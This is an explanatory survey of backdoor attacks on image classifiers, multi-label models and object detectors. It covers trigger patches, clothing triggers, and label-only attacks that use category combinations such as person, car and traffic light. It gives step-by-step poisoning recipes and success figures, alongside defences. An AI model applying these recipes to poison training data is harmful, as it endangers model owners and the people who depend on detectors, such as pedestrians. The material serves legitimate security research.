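# Backdoor attacks on multi-label models and domain adaptation

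## Backdoors, multi-label models and domain adaptation explained

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, object or combination of objects chosen by the attacker. The model works as its owner expects on every other input. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the first attack of this kind, against image classifiers that give each picture a single label.

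Two other settings change what an attacker can do. Multi-label models and object detectors identify several things in one image, so their training data also record which things appear together, and an attacker can change this information with false annotations. Domain adaptation adjusts a model trained on one kind of image to work on another kind, often using data from different owners, and a backdoor may still work afterward.

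The practical danger of these attacks remains uncertain. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write that hidden triggers are not currently appearing in the wild. Tests of models from public repositories with the programme's detection methods found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems, but they warn that this does not guarantee safety. Nearly everything known about these attacks therefore comes from experiments in which researchers carried out the attacks themselves.

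### The standard recipe

Gu and colleagues used traffic signs as an example. An attacker wants a sign-reading system to mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign whenever the stop sign has a yellow square on it, about the size of a sticky note. The attacker picks some of the training images at random, pastes the square onto the signs, and changes their labels to "speed limit". The victim then trains a network on the whole set as usual. Training strengthens any feature that predicts the label, and the square predicts "speed limit" reliably, so the network learns the square alongside the real features of signs. Once the system is in use, the attacker sticks a yellow square on a real stop sign to make the system read it as a speed-limit sign.

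The backdoored network can be pictured as two networks, one that classifies signs and one that detects yellow squares, with a final step that lets the second override the first. An attacker who cannot change the victim's architecture has to fit both jobs into a single network. Gu and colleagues point out that poisoned training data can do this, because training finds weights that serve both purposes.

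Ordinary testing does not expose the backdoor. A buyer typically holds back some labelled images, measures the model's accuracy on them and accepts the model if it is high enough. Those images contain no yellow squares, so the test never triggers the backdoor. The attacker therefore wants to keep accuracy high on normal inputs while controlling the output on triggered ones, and these aims conflict to some degree. An attack is targeted if the attacker chooses the specific wrong answer, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

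### Poisoning rate, clean accuracy and attack success rate

Three numbers describe almost every experiment in this field.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. If the attacker changes 100 images in a training set of 50,000, the rate is 0.2%. Papers differ in how they calculate it. In the BadNets procedure, the attacker adds triggered copies of images and keeps the originals, so copies of 10% of the images make up only about 9% of the enlarged set. This difference grows as the attacker copies more images. If the attacker copies every image, half of the enlarged set is poisoned.

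Clean accuracy is accuracy on test inputs without a trigger. A backdoored model that correctly classifies 9,400 of 10,000 trigger-free test images has a clean accuracy of 94%. This figure means little unless it is compared with the clean accuracy of a model of the same design trained without the backdoor. If that model scores 94.3%, the backdoor has lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, and this drop might make an owner suspicious.

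The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, exclude images that already belong to the attacker's target class. Suppose the target is "bird" and 100 of the 1,000 test images show birds. The attacker adds the trigger to the other 900, and the model classifies 810 of them as birds, so the ASR is 90%. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, give a formula that includes the target class. The 100 real birds then count as successes too, provided the model still recognises them, and the ASR rises to 91%. The gap is larger for weaker triggers. If a trigger has no effect and the model classifies every image correctly, the ASR is 0% by the first formula and 10% by the second.

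### Several labels for one picture

A single-label classifier makes its categories compete: more confidence in "cat" means less in "dog". A multi-label model decides separately for each category whether it is present in the input. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Clean-Image Backdoor*, write the annotation of an image as a binary vector

y = (l1, l2, ..., lK),

where K is the number of categories and each entry is 1 if the category is present and 0 if it is absent. Take five categories in the order person, car, traffic light, dog, frisbee. A street scene with a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light has the annotation (1, 1, 1, 0, 0), and a picture of a dog catching a frisbee in an empty park has (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). The model returns five scores between 0 and 1, which need not add up to anything in particular, and a cut-off such as 0.5 turns each score into a yes or a no. Training usually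 adds up K separate penalties, one for each yes-or-no decision:

loss = −Σ [ lk log pk + (1 − lk) log(1 − pk) ],

where pk is the model's score for category k.

In this format, the poisoning rate depends on whether one counts images or individual label entries. Chen and colleagues count altered images. In a set of 1,000 images with 80 categories, an attacker who flips one entry in each of 10 annotations has poisoned 1% of the images but only 10 of 80,000 entries, or 0.0125%. Success also needs a more careful definition than in the single-label case. An attack meant to remove the label "traffic light" can succeed only on images that contain a traffic light, and an evaluator has to decide whether the attack still counts as successful if the model also gets "car" wrong.

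The formula treats the K decisions as separate, but in a trained network they are linked, because they all use the same internal features and because certain objects often appear together in photographs. *Rethinking Multi-Label Image Classification With Deep Learning* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an indistinct board, which is probably a snowboard in a snowy scene and probably a skateboard in a street. Using such context makes models more accurate, but it can also mislead them. *Correlative and Discriminative Label Grouping for Multi-Label Visual Prompt Tuning* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows a model that reports a dog in a picture because there is a frisbee in it. The paper puts the probability of a dog, given a frisbee, at 0.23.

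Some models build these regularities in deliberately. *Multi-Label Image Recognition with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2019) introduced ML-GCN, which many later designs follow. The model counts how often each pair of categories occurs together in the training annotations, turns the counts into conditional probabilities, discards links below a threshold, and passes information between categories along the remaining links. The links have a direction. If 200 training images show a frisbee and 46 of those also show a dog, the probability of a dog given a frisbee is 46/200, or 0.23. If 2,000 images show a dog, the probability of a frisbee given a dog is 46/2,000, or 0.023. With a threshold of 0.2, the model would keep the link from "frisbee" to "dog" and discard the reverse link.

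The counts behind these probabilities come from the annotations, so an attacker can change the probabilities by editing the annotations. Deleting "dog" from ten of those 46 annotations would lower the first probability to 0.18, below the threshold, and remove the link without changing any pixels. A model with no explicit graph also learns its associations from the annotations, so false annotations can teach it false associations. The label-only attacks of 2023 exploit this, using a combination of ordinary categories as the trigger.

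Object detection goes further than multi-label classification because a detector must also locate each instance of an object by drawing a rectangular box around it. For a photograph of four zebras, a multi-label model outputs a single "zebra" label, while a detector should return four boxes, each with a category and a confidence score. Because the annotations also contain boxes, an attacker can falsify more of the data and the model can fail in more ways. Reese and colleagues report that the organisers of TrojAI's detection rounds built triggers to delete a box, add a spurious one, move one or change its category.

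### Mean average precision

Accuracy is a poor metric for multi-label models because most categories are absent from most images, so a model that predicted every category to be absent would be right most of the time. The standard metric is mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well a model ranks images that contain a category above those that do not.

It is calculated from precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the model finds. For one category, say "dog", the evaluator sorts the test images by the model's dog score, highest first, and computes both quantities at each step down the list. Suppose three of six images show dogs, and they rank first, third and fourth. At the first dog, precision is 1/1 and recall is 1/3. At the second, both are 2/3. At the third, precision is 3/4 and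 recall is 3/3.

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) describes the usual calculation, which first replaces the precision at each point with the highest precision found at the same or any higher recall. Here the 2/3 becomes 3/4, and the AP is (1 + 0.75 + 0.75)/3, or about 0.83. Averaging the AP over all categories gives the mAP.

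Scoring detectors requires one more rule, because a predicted box can be only roughly right. The evaluator divides the area that the predicted and true boxes share by the total area they cover, a ratio called intersection over union. Under PASCAL VOC, a long-standing benchmark, a detection counts as correct only if this ratio exceeds 50%. If two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels are offset sideways by three pixels, they share 70 of the 130 pixels they cover, or 54%, and the detection passes. With an offset of four pixels, they share 60 of 140, or 43%, and it fails.

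Because mAP is an average over categories, an owner who checks only the mAP could miss serious damage to a single category, even damage that shows on clean images. In a benchmark of 80 categories, one category's AP could fall from 0.80 to 0.40 and the mAP would drop by only half a percentage point.

### Domain shift and adaptation

Models do best on images like those they learned from. A classifier that learned household objects from product photographs may fail to recognise a kettle in an ink drawing. The object and its label are the same, but the drawing lacks the shine, colour and surface texture that helped the classifier in the photographs. This mismatch between the photographs and the drawings is called domain shift. The photographs are the source domain, the labelled data from which the model first learns, and the drawings are the target domain, the differently distributed data on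 which someone wants to use it.

If the drawings had labels, the remedy would be simple. Gu and colleagues studied that easier case, which they called transfer learning, in which a user downloads a network trained on US traffic signs and retrains part of it on labelled Swedish ones. But labels cost money, and much of the research on adaptation assumes that the target domain has none.

In unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA), one party holds the labelled source data and the unlabelled target data together and trains on both. "Unsupervised" refers only to the target; the source labels are essential. A typical method minimises a sum of two terms: the usual classification error on the labelled photographs, plus a term that uses the unlabelled drawings. The second term may, for example, push the network to represent photographs and drawings so similarly that an auxiliary classifier cannot tell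 which domain an image came from. A boundary between kettles and teapots learned from photographs then has a chance of holding for drawings too. (The initials UDA also stand for Unsupervised Data Augmentation, an unrelated training method.)

Source-free domain adaptation (SFDA), which some papers call model adaptation, splits the work between two parties. One trains a model on labelled source data and hands over only the trained model. The other adapts that model using unlabelled target images and never sees the source data, perhaps because they are private, commercially valuable or too large to move. Withholding the source data protects them but also prevents the recipient from checking them.

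Both settings make heavy use of pseudo-labels, which are labels that a model assigns to unlabelled examples and then trains on. For example, the source model might label a drawing "kettle" with a score of 0.94. If the method keeps every prediction above 0.90, the drawing joins the training set as a kettle. After each round of training, the model labels the drawings again, ideally more accurately. But a drawing of a watering can that scores 0.92 as a kettle also joins the training set, and the model then trains on its own mistake, with no human annotator to correct it. This weakness exists even without an attacker, but an attacker who can influence the model's predictions on target images can also influence the labels it learns from next.

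### Where an attacker can enter

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows, can change and wants. In the settings above, the attacker's position in the supply chain determines most of these.

| Position | What the attacker can change | What normally stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Labels and boxes | The images and the training procedure |
| Image supplier | Training images, sometimes with their labels | The training procedure |
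| Source data owner | Source images and source labels | The target data and the training that combines the two |
| Source model provider | The source data, the training procedure and the model's weights | The target data and the adaptation |
| Target data supplier | Unlabelled target images | The source data, the source labels and the pseudo-labels, except indirectly |

The annotator is a realistic attacker because companies often send labelling to outside contractors. In *Clean-Image Backdoor*, Chen and colleagues assume a contractor who can mislabel a small portion of the training set but cannot edit or add images, and who knows neither the model's structure nor its loss function. An attacker can also supply images without being a contractor. Reese and colleagues describe large public datasets whose files are spread across many web servers. When a server's domain name lapses, anyone can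 buy it and serve altered files to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. An attacker could supply altered target data the same way, since many adaptation projects use unlabelled images from the web.

The source model provider is in the strongest position because it controls everything up to the handover. Gu and colleagues already assumed that such an attacker could alter the training procedure or set the weights by hand. The provider cannot control the recipient's later training, which might weaken the backdoor, so the 2023 source models that stay backdoored after adaptation drew attention. One party can also hold two positions, as in SFDA, where the source data owner is often the model provider too.

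Every position in the table concerns training. But a backdoor attacker usually also needs influence over the inputs at test time, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. This is because someone has to include the trigger in an input to the finished model.

### Clean-image and clean-label backdoors

Two terms in this literature that use the word "clean" are almost certain to cause confusion. In both, "clean" describes the part of the training example that the attacker leaves unchanged.

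A clean-label backdoor comes from altered images whose labels stay correct. A picture of a bird gets a trigger in the corner and is still labelled "bird", so a reviewer who compares picture and label finds nothing wrong. Getting the model to rely on the trigger is difficult because, as Turner and colleagues explain, a network can recognise an ordinary bird by its shape and plumage and has little need for a mark in the corner. They therefore alter the pictures slightly to make the birds harder to recognise, which leaves the trigger as the easier clue. This attack suits someone who can submit data but does not control the labelling. NIST gives the example of malware files that attackers upload to a security service, which then labels them with antivirus software.

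In a clean-image backdoor attack, the attacker changes only the training labels and leaves the images intact. Comparing the image files with the originals would therefore reveal nothing, though checking the labels carefully might. Because the attacker cannot add anything to the training images, the trigger has to be something already in them. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) gives the example of cloudy weather. If every training image taken on a cloudy day carries the attacker's chosen label, the model may learn to predict that label from cloudy weather. The need for an existing trigger also limits the poisoning rate. An attacker who wants to relabel 1% of the images has to find a feature that about 1% of them share. If the feature is more common, some images that contain it would keep their true labels and weaken its association with the chosen label. If it is much rarer, the model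 would see too few examples to learn the association reliably.

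## 2020 to 2022: image triggers reach multi-label classifiers and object detectors

Early attacks on multi-label models and object detectors followed the *BadNets* method of adding a trigger to some training images and falsifying their annotations. A single-label attacker overwrites one label per image, but these attackers had to choose which of an image's many labels or bounding boxes to change.

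### Chest X-rays

Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Matters*, attacked a model that reads chest X-rays. They used a public collection of 112,120 images, each annotated for the presence or absence of 14 diseases. Their attacker can add images to the training set but doesn't need to take part in training. The attacker puts a few black pixels on an X-ray, then marks one target disease as present and the other 13 as absent. This removes real diseases from the annotation as well as adding a false one.

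The ASR is the share of triggered images on which the model's score for the target disease reached a threshold, counting only images whose true annotation lacked that disease. With the trigger on 40% of the training images, the ASR was nearly 100% at a threshold of 0.9, even for a single-pixel trigger. These are the best values from any point in training. For a trigger of three by three pixels, the worst value was 67%. A control run on clean data had an ASR of 27% at a threshold of 0.9 and 57% at 0.6, so a high ASR at the looser threshold is weak evidence of a backdoor.

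On clean images, the model with the three-by-three trigger ranked diseased images above healthy ones about as well as the control did (0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance). However, heat maps of the image regions that influenced the model shifted towards the trigger, and Nwadike and colleagues suggest that radiologists could use such maps to question a suspicious prediction.

This is still a single-label attack in a multi-label format. It does not exploit how diseases occur together. Few attackers could alter 40% of a hospital's training images.

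### Two operations on a detector's training data

For detectors, Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection*, write the annotation of one object as

a = (x̂, ŷ, w, h, c),

where x̂ and ŷ give the centre of the box, w and h its width and height, and c the object's class. A person in the middle of a small photograph might have the annotation (200, 150, 80, 160, person). An image with several objects has one such entry for each.

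Poisoning then consists of two operations, one on the image x and one on the annotation:

Gx(x) = λ·t + (1 − λ)·x,  Ga(a) = a′.

Here t is the trigger and λ sets its opacity at each pixel. A λ of 0 keeps the original pixel, a λ of 1 replaces it with the trigger, and values in between blend the two. The attacker applies both operations to a chosen share of the training set.

The attacks all alter the image in almost the same way, apart from where they place the trigger. The change to the annotations determines what the backdoor does. Replacing "person" with "car" in the example teaches the detector to misclassify the person, deleting the entry teaches it to miss the person, and adding an entry where there is no object teaches it to detect one.

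### BadDet

*BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) tested all of these goals. The attacker publishes a poisoned dataset and has no access to the training that follows. The attacks targeted the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions likely to contain an object and then classifies them, and the one-stage detector YOLOv3, which predicts boxes and classes in a single pass. The training data came from PASCAL VOC, which has 20 categories, and the larger COCO, which has 80. The trigger was a small, half-transparent chessboard, and the target class was "person".

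| Attacker's goal | Where the trigger goes | What changes in the annotation | Poisoning rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invent an object | A random position | A new "person" box around the trigger | 10% | 95–98% |
| Change the class of the object under the trigger | The corner of each box that is not a person | The class becomes "person"; the box stays | 30% | 59–88% |
| Change the class of every object | The top left corner of the image | Every class becomes "person"; the boxes stay | 30% | 47–76% |
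| Make an object vanish | The corner of each "person" box | The "person" boxes disappear | 20% | 55–80% |

Making the detector report a nonexistent object was easiest, probably because the detector only has to recognise the trigger. To make the detector miss a person, the trigger has to cancel out the person's visible features. A single trigger that must change the predicted class of every object in the image may also be far from the objects it affects.

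The vanishing attack shows how mAP can mask a large drop in one category. Faster R-CNN's average precision for "person" fell from 56.8% on clean COCO images to 11.2% on triggered ones, but its mAP over all 80 categories only fell from 36.9% to 36.1%. On clean models, the trigger made fewer than 5% of people vanish, so it was not simply hiding them from view.

Rare categories are harder to remove. When Chan and colleagues changed the target to "sheep", they could poison only 1% of the images with the vanishing attack, and the ASR dropped to 37%.

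Chan and colleagues also retrained the COCO detectors on clean VOC images, as a user might do with a downloaded model. The attack that produces false detections of people still had an ASR of 92–94%, and the vanishing attack had 51–63%. Both attacks that change classes fell below 19%. They attribute this to categories that cover different objects in the two datasets. For example, "TV" includes computer monitors and laptops in VOC, but only televisions in COCO. After retraining, the trigger caused 38% of cars to be detected as people, but only 5% of TVs.

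Their defence, Detector Cleanse, checks images while the detector is in use. It blends pieces of 100 clean objects into each predicted box and measures how uncertain the detector becomes about the class. Blending makes an ordinary object ambiguous, but a trigger keeps forcing the same answer, so unusually low uncertainty suggests a trigger. For attacks that make objects vanish, unusually high uncertainty does. At one setting, the defence correctly identified 83% to 91% of 1,000 VOC images as clean or triggered, depending on the attack. Half of the images were triggered. The defence relies on the trigger being small and having one strong pattern, and a trigger made from a larger object or a combination of objects may not have these properties.

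### Making any object vanish

BadDet removes objects of one chosen class, whereas Luo and colleagues wanted objects of any class to go undetected if they carried the trigger. They put a white patch covering 1% of the box on randomly selected objects and set the width and height of those boxes to zero, which turns the earlier example into (200, 150, 0, 0, person). The attacker again controls only the data, and the poisoning rate was 5%.

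On COCO images with the patch on every object, a backdoored Faster R-CNN scored 10.6% mAP, against 35.2% for a clean model. On images without the patch, the backdoored model scored 36.9% and the clean model 37.4%. Two other detectors gave similar results. Fine-tuning the backdoored Faster R-CNN on a small clean set still left its mAP below 15% on images with the patch.

However, a low mAP does not prove that objects vanished. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack in *BadDet+* and found that detectors often returned duplicate boxes, or phantom boxes near the object, which also lower the mAP. They suspect that the zero-sized boxes in the training data cause this. When they counted only the objects that disappeared, the ASR was 98% on DINO, a transformer-based detector, but 44% on Faster R-CNN and 29% on FCOS. The backdoor was also not always hard to notice, since it cut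 the clean mAP of Faster R-CNN from 37.0% to 20.4% in their runs. Deleting the zero-sized boxes recovered most of that loss, but the ASR on Faster R-CNN stayed at about 40%.

They found a different flaw in BadDet's class-changing attack. A detector can return two boxes for one object, one with the attacker's class and one with the true class. The usual attack success rate (ASR) counts this as a success. The ASR exceeded 99% on all three detectors, yet they still found the true class for 45% to 76% of the triggered objects. A system that brakes for every detected pedestrian might therefore still brake for one that the attack was meant to relabel.

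Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoned data alone cannot reliably plant these backdoors, even at higher poisoning rates. Their version adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the detector confidently assigns the true class to a triggered object. This lowers detection of the true class to about 3% or less while keeping the attack success rate above 97%, but the attacker must control training.

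### Clothes and umbrellas as triggers

Chessboard and white-patch triggers are convenient in a laboratory, but in a real attack someone has to get them in front of a camera. In *Dangerous Cloak*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) used a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, which cost about $3.50 online, as the trigger. They filmed volunteers in this shirt and in shirts of other colours, took about 500 frames, and drew a box around everyone except the person in the blue shirt. These frames made up about 3% of the training set. The trigger was already in the scene, so no pixels had to be edited, but the attacker still had to supply the frames.

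They then tested the detectors on videos shot indoors, outdoors, in a car-park entrance and among crowds, counting the share of frames in which the wearer went undetected. With YOLOv3, this share averaged 86%, and the attack was weaker in poor light and at a distance. Adding 50 poisoned images that covered those conditions raised the average to 98%. Clean mAP fell slightly, from 86.19% to 86.14%. When the wearer walked away from the camera and the bear was out of sight, the detector found them as usual.

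The same data achieved an average ASR of only 14% on Faster R-CNN. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the detector's training, which samples only some of the background regions in each image and so seldom uses the unboxed wearer as an example of background. They raised the ASR to 94% by changing the training to force the detector to treat the wearer as background and to represent the wearer like a blank grey block. Their conclusion that poisoning alone cannot backdoor two-stage detectors is too strong, because BadDet made people vanish from Faster R-CNN's detections with poisoned data only, at an ASR of 67% to 80%. However, BadDet altered 20% of the images and pasted its trigger on digitally.

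Retraining a backdoored CenterNet, another one-stage detector, on clean data with two new categories lowered its average attack success rate from 99% to 79%.

A trigger can also consist of things the model already recognises. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, backdoored a detector so that it output "traffic light" for a person holding an umbrella overhead. The trigger was the combination, so any person and any umbrella would work.

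To build such a backdoor, the attacker merges material from two classes into new training examples and gives them the target label. Merging leaves artificial edges, which the model could learn as the trigger by mistake. The attacker therefore adds merged examples made from a single class, with their correct label, so that the edges do not predict any label. Across seven tasks, including text classification, face recognition and object detection with three YOLOv3 detectors, the average ASR was 76.5% and accuracy fell by 0.5%. Lin and colleagues assume an attacker who trains the model and has full knowledge of it. Ordinary combinations also carry a risk for the attacker, because an owner who tests the detector on street photographs from a rainy day may set off the backdoor by accident.

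### Correct annotations, altered images

Anyone who checks the annotations can spot missing boxes and wrong classes. But in *Attacking by Aligning*, Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023) planted clean-label backdoors in detectors, so every annotation stayed correct.

Two attacks exploited the fact that a detector learns what background looks like as well as what objects look like. The first made objects vanish by scattering five small noise patches over the object-free parts of each poisoned image. The detector learned to associate the patch with background, so a patch on an object of any class made the detector treat that object as background too. The second made the detector report objects that weren't there, by placing the patch inside correctly labelled boxes of the target class during training. With "hair dryer" as the target, this required altering only 0.16% of COCO's training images.

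Inventing objects worked on all four detectors they tried, with an ASR between 92% and 99%. Making objects vanish worked less consistently. The ASR was 94% on YOLOv3 and 86% on the newer YOLOv8 with 10% of the training images poisoned. Even with every training image poisoned, it was only 77% on Faster R-CNN and 51% on DETR, an early transformer detector. An attacker who can alter every image loses most of the advantage of leaving the annotations alone. The vanishing attack also depends on trigger size. When Dunnett and colleagues scaled the patch to the size of each object, as happens when a real sticker comes closer to a camera, the ASR was between 32% and 38% on their three detectors.

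### What still limits image triggers in 2026

In *DETOUR* (April 2026), Liu, Qiao and colleagues regard a fixed trigger as the main obstacle to using these attacks outside the laboratory. Many experiments insert the trigger at the same place, size and angle in training and testing, but an attacker in front of a real camera cannot precisely control any of these. The researchers also consider nearly invisible triggers impractical because a camera may not pick them up.

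Their measurements on DETR support the point about position. When the patch was always inserted in one spot during training, the attack that changed objects' classes had an ASR of 85% at that spot but 4% when averaged over positions across the whole image. The vanishing attack had ASRs of 97% and 16%, respectively. Trigger size also mattered in another experiment, where shrinking a 50-pixel trigger to 10 pixels reduced the ASR from 87% to below 10%.

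DETOUR uses a mug as the trigger. Liu and colleagues photographed it from many angles and inserted it into training images at varying sizes and positions, so that the detector would learn to recognize it from any view. They report a 70.81% higher attack success rate across positions than earlier methods achieved. But the attacker needs complete control of the training, and alters 30% of the images to change objects' classes or 70% to make objects go undetected.

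Earlier work had already addressed part of this problem. Chan and colleagues ran a version of BadDet with random trigger positions in both training and testing, and the ASR hardly changed. The T-shirt videos varied distance, angle and light. Relying on a fixed position is therefore a weakness of particular experiments more than of image triggers in general, though making a trigger work under varied conditions takes more poisoned data, more control over training, or both.

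All the attacks from those on chest X-rays to DETOUR require the attacker to edit training images or add new ones. The clean-image backdoor of 2023 removed that requirement.

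## 2023: category combinations as triggers, planted by changing labels only

Chen and colleagues presented their clean-image backdoor in 2023 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Its trigger is a combination of ordinary categories, such as a person, a car and a traffic light in one photograph. The attacker finds training images that already show this combination and falsifies their labels, for example by deleting "traffic light". A model trained on these labels tends to miss the traffic light when a person and a car are also in view.

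The attacker is the outside annotator described earlier, who can change only labels and cannot influence training details such as batch order. Earlier backdoor attacks that left the training images unchanged needed more access. One required control of the training procedure and a victim who keeps dropout (randomly switching off neurons) running after deployment. Another required control of the batch order and a trigger covering at least 30% of the image. Label-flipping attacks needed only the labels, but they lower a model's overall accuracy and give the attacker no trigger.

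In the closest predecessor, *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022), Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched the public collections ImageNet and Open Images for objects that often appear next to other objects. One of their examples is a pencil. If every picture of a table with a pencil on it is labeled "chair", a model learns to call a table a chair when there is a pencil on it. They were building research datasets, so they could choose which images to include, whereas an annotator has to work with whatever images the client sends. They also gave each image only one label.

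### Choosing the trigger

COCO has 80 categories and therefore 2^80 possible combinations, or about 10^24. Chen and colleagues narrow these down in three steps.

The attacker first discards combinations above a certain length. Most images contain few categories, and no COCO image contains more than 18, so long combinations rarely or never occur.

The attacker next checks what share of training images contain each combination, since this share becomes the poisoning rate. They keep only combinations that are common enough for the model to learn the backdoor but rare enough that the owner is unlikely to notice the false labels.

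From this shortlist, the attacker picks the combination that would do the most damage in practice. If the target is a self-driving car, the combination of a person, a car and a traffic light would be an obvious choice. This step depends on the attacker's judgement and on what the victim will use the model for.

To test the effect of length, Chen and colleagues took five COCO combinations of two to six categories and poisoned 280 images for each, about 0.35% of the training set. The ASR fell as the combinations grew longer. They attribute this to correctly labelled images that contain only part of the combination, which weaken the backdoor. With {person, car, traffic light} as the trigger, images that show a traffic light but lack a person, a car or both keep their "traffic light" label, so the model learns to keep reporting traffic lights. A trigger of three categories has three partial combinations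 that include the target, and a trigger of six has 31. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment used only one combination of each length, so the categories changed along with the length.

A second experiment used five combinations of equal length that occurred in different numbers of images. The ASR rose steadily with the poisoning rate while mAP hardly changed, and Chen and colleagues concluded that a rate of 1.5% is enough for an effective attack.

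### Choosing which label to falsify

The attacker can make the model miss an object that is present, report one that is absent, or replace one with another. In each case the attacker wants the false annotation to look natural.

To make an object disappear, the attacker deletes the trigger category that is least expected given the others. Chen and colleagues rank the candidates by the conditional probability P(A | B), where A is the presence of the candidate and B is the presence of the trigger. Under that definition, the probability is always 1 for any category in the trigger, so B presumably means the presence of the trigger's other categories.

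The published counts for VOC 2007 support that reading. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2007 (VOC2007) Development Kit* (Everingham and Winn, 2007) lists 5,011 images for training and validation, of which 2,008 show a person and 713 show a car. Chen and colleagues used {person, car} as the trigger and reported a 5% poisoning rate, so about 250 images show both. The probability of a car given a person is about 12% (250/2,008), and the probability of a person given a car is about 35% (250/713). They deleted "car", the less expected of the two labels. For {person, car, traffic light} on COCO, they deleted "traffic light".

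To make the model report an absent object, the attacker adds the category most strongly associated with the trigger, which on COCO is "truck". A truck in a street scene is unlikely to surprise anyone who checks the annotations. To cause a misclassification, the attacker deletes "traffic light" and adds "truck". The attacker makes the chosen change in every training image where the trigger appears.

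### How 150 deletions change what the model learns

Suppose a training set has 10,000 images and 80 categories, which makes 800,000 label entries. A person and a car appear together in 600 images, and 150 of those also show a traffic light. Traffic lights appear in 550 images in all. The attacker deletes the "traffic light" label from the 150 images that show all three.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
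| "Traffic light" among all 10,000 images | 550 (5.5%) | 400 (4%) |
| "Traffic light" among the 600 images with a person and a car | 150 (25%) | 0 (0%) |

The attacker has poisoned 1.5% of the images but changed only 150 of the 800,000 label entries, or about 0.02%. An owner who checked how common each category is would notice a modest drop for traffic lights only if they knew the true figure. The large change is in how the labels occur together.

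Chen and colleagues explain in a plain-language summary of their work that the attacker uses the model's reliance on such associations to teach it a harmful one.

The model learns the association through the loss. On a relabelled image, the label for "traffic light" is 0, so the penalty is −log(1 − p), where p is the model's score. This penalty is 2.3 for a score of 0.9 and 0.1 for a score of 0.1. On the other 400 images with traffic lights, the penalty is −log p, which is large when the score is low. The model can keep both penalties small by reporting traffic lights except when a person and a car are also present.

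The model might also learn a looser rule, such as ignoring traffic lights at any busy junction. Chen and colleagues write that the model behaves normally on images that lack part of the trigger, but their only evidence is the overall mAP. Separate results for images where traffic lights appear with a person or a car, but not both, would show how precisely the model has learned the combination.

The two attacked models treat co-occurrence differently. ML-GCN has an explicit graph of category pairs, and false annotations can remove links from it, as in the earlier example of dogs and frisbees. But this graph cannot express a rule about a person and a car together, so the network has to learn that rule from the images.

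The other model, described in *ML-Decoder* (2021), has no such graph. It uses a set of queries to find categories in an image's features, and omits the usual step in which the queries exchange information. The attack works on both models, so it does not need an explicit representation of label co-occurrence, and the image features alone can carry the false association.

### Which images does the attacker relabel?

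Chen and colleagues describe the relabelling inconsistently. When they explain the effect of trigger length, they write that they relabelled only images "containing the exact category combination". However, the algorithm in their appendix relabels every image whose annotation includes all of the trigger's categories, even if it also includes others.

The difference could matter a good deal. If only 50 of the 150 images in the example show a person, a car, a traffic light and nothing else, the exact rule would relabel those 50. The other 100 would keep their traffic-light labels, so the share of images with a person and a car that are also labeled with a traffic light would fall from 25% to 17% instead of 0, and the remaining labels would contradict the backdoor.

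The algorithm probably describes what they did more accurately. Their example of a triggered image includes a bus and a handbag as well as the three trigger categories, and they expect the backdoor to respond to any image that contains the full trigger. By "exact" they may have meant "complete". Their explanation of why long triggers are weak holds under either reading.

### How much of the labelling must the attacker control?

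The attack assumes that one dishonest party decides the final annotation, but COCO was not annotated that way. For *Microsoft COCO* (2014), Lin, Maire and colleagues had eight crowd workers look at each image and counted a category as present if any of them marked it. An attacker could delete a traffic light label only if all eight workers left it out. A single worker could add a false truck label, but the later stages would probably catch it, because other workers had to mark each truck and outline it, and they could report that there was none.

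A single malicious worker therefore could not have carried out the disappearance attack on COCO. The company that ran the labelling could have, and so could a worker in a cheaper arrangement where only one person labels each image. The attacker also needs to see enough of the dataset to count category combinations, so a contractor with access to all of it is a more likely attacker.

Chen and colleagues argue that the false labels would be hard to tell from honest mistakes, citing a report that 30% of Google's emotions dataset, a collection of text, is mislabelled. This is a fair point about any single annotation, but together the false labels follow a pattern that random mistakes would not produce, since each removes the same category when the same other categories are present.

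### Results on images and text

The main experiments tested the disappearance attack on VOC 2007, VOC 2012 and COCO. The poisoning rate was 5% for {person, car} on the two VOC datasets and 1.5% for {person, car, traffic light} on COCO.

| Dataset and model | mAP, clean model | mAP, backdoored model | Clean model's errors on trigger images | ASR, final model | Highest ASR during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
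| VOC 2007, ML-Decoder | 95.2% | 93.7% | 9.4% | 88.1% | 91.0% |
| VOC 2007, ML-GCN | 90.8% | 89.9% | 23.6% | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| VOC 2012, ML-Decoder | 95.0% | 93.5% | 10.4% | 85.5% | 91.9% |
| VOC 2012, ML-GCN | 90.1% | 89.2% | 27.8% | 85.0% | 98.0% |
| COCO, ML-Decoder | 90.0% | 89.5% | 9.6% | 89.1% | 95.0% |
| COCO, ML-GCN | 82.6% | 82.3% | 36.6% | 96.1% | 98.2% |

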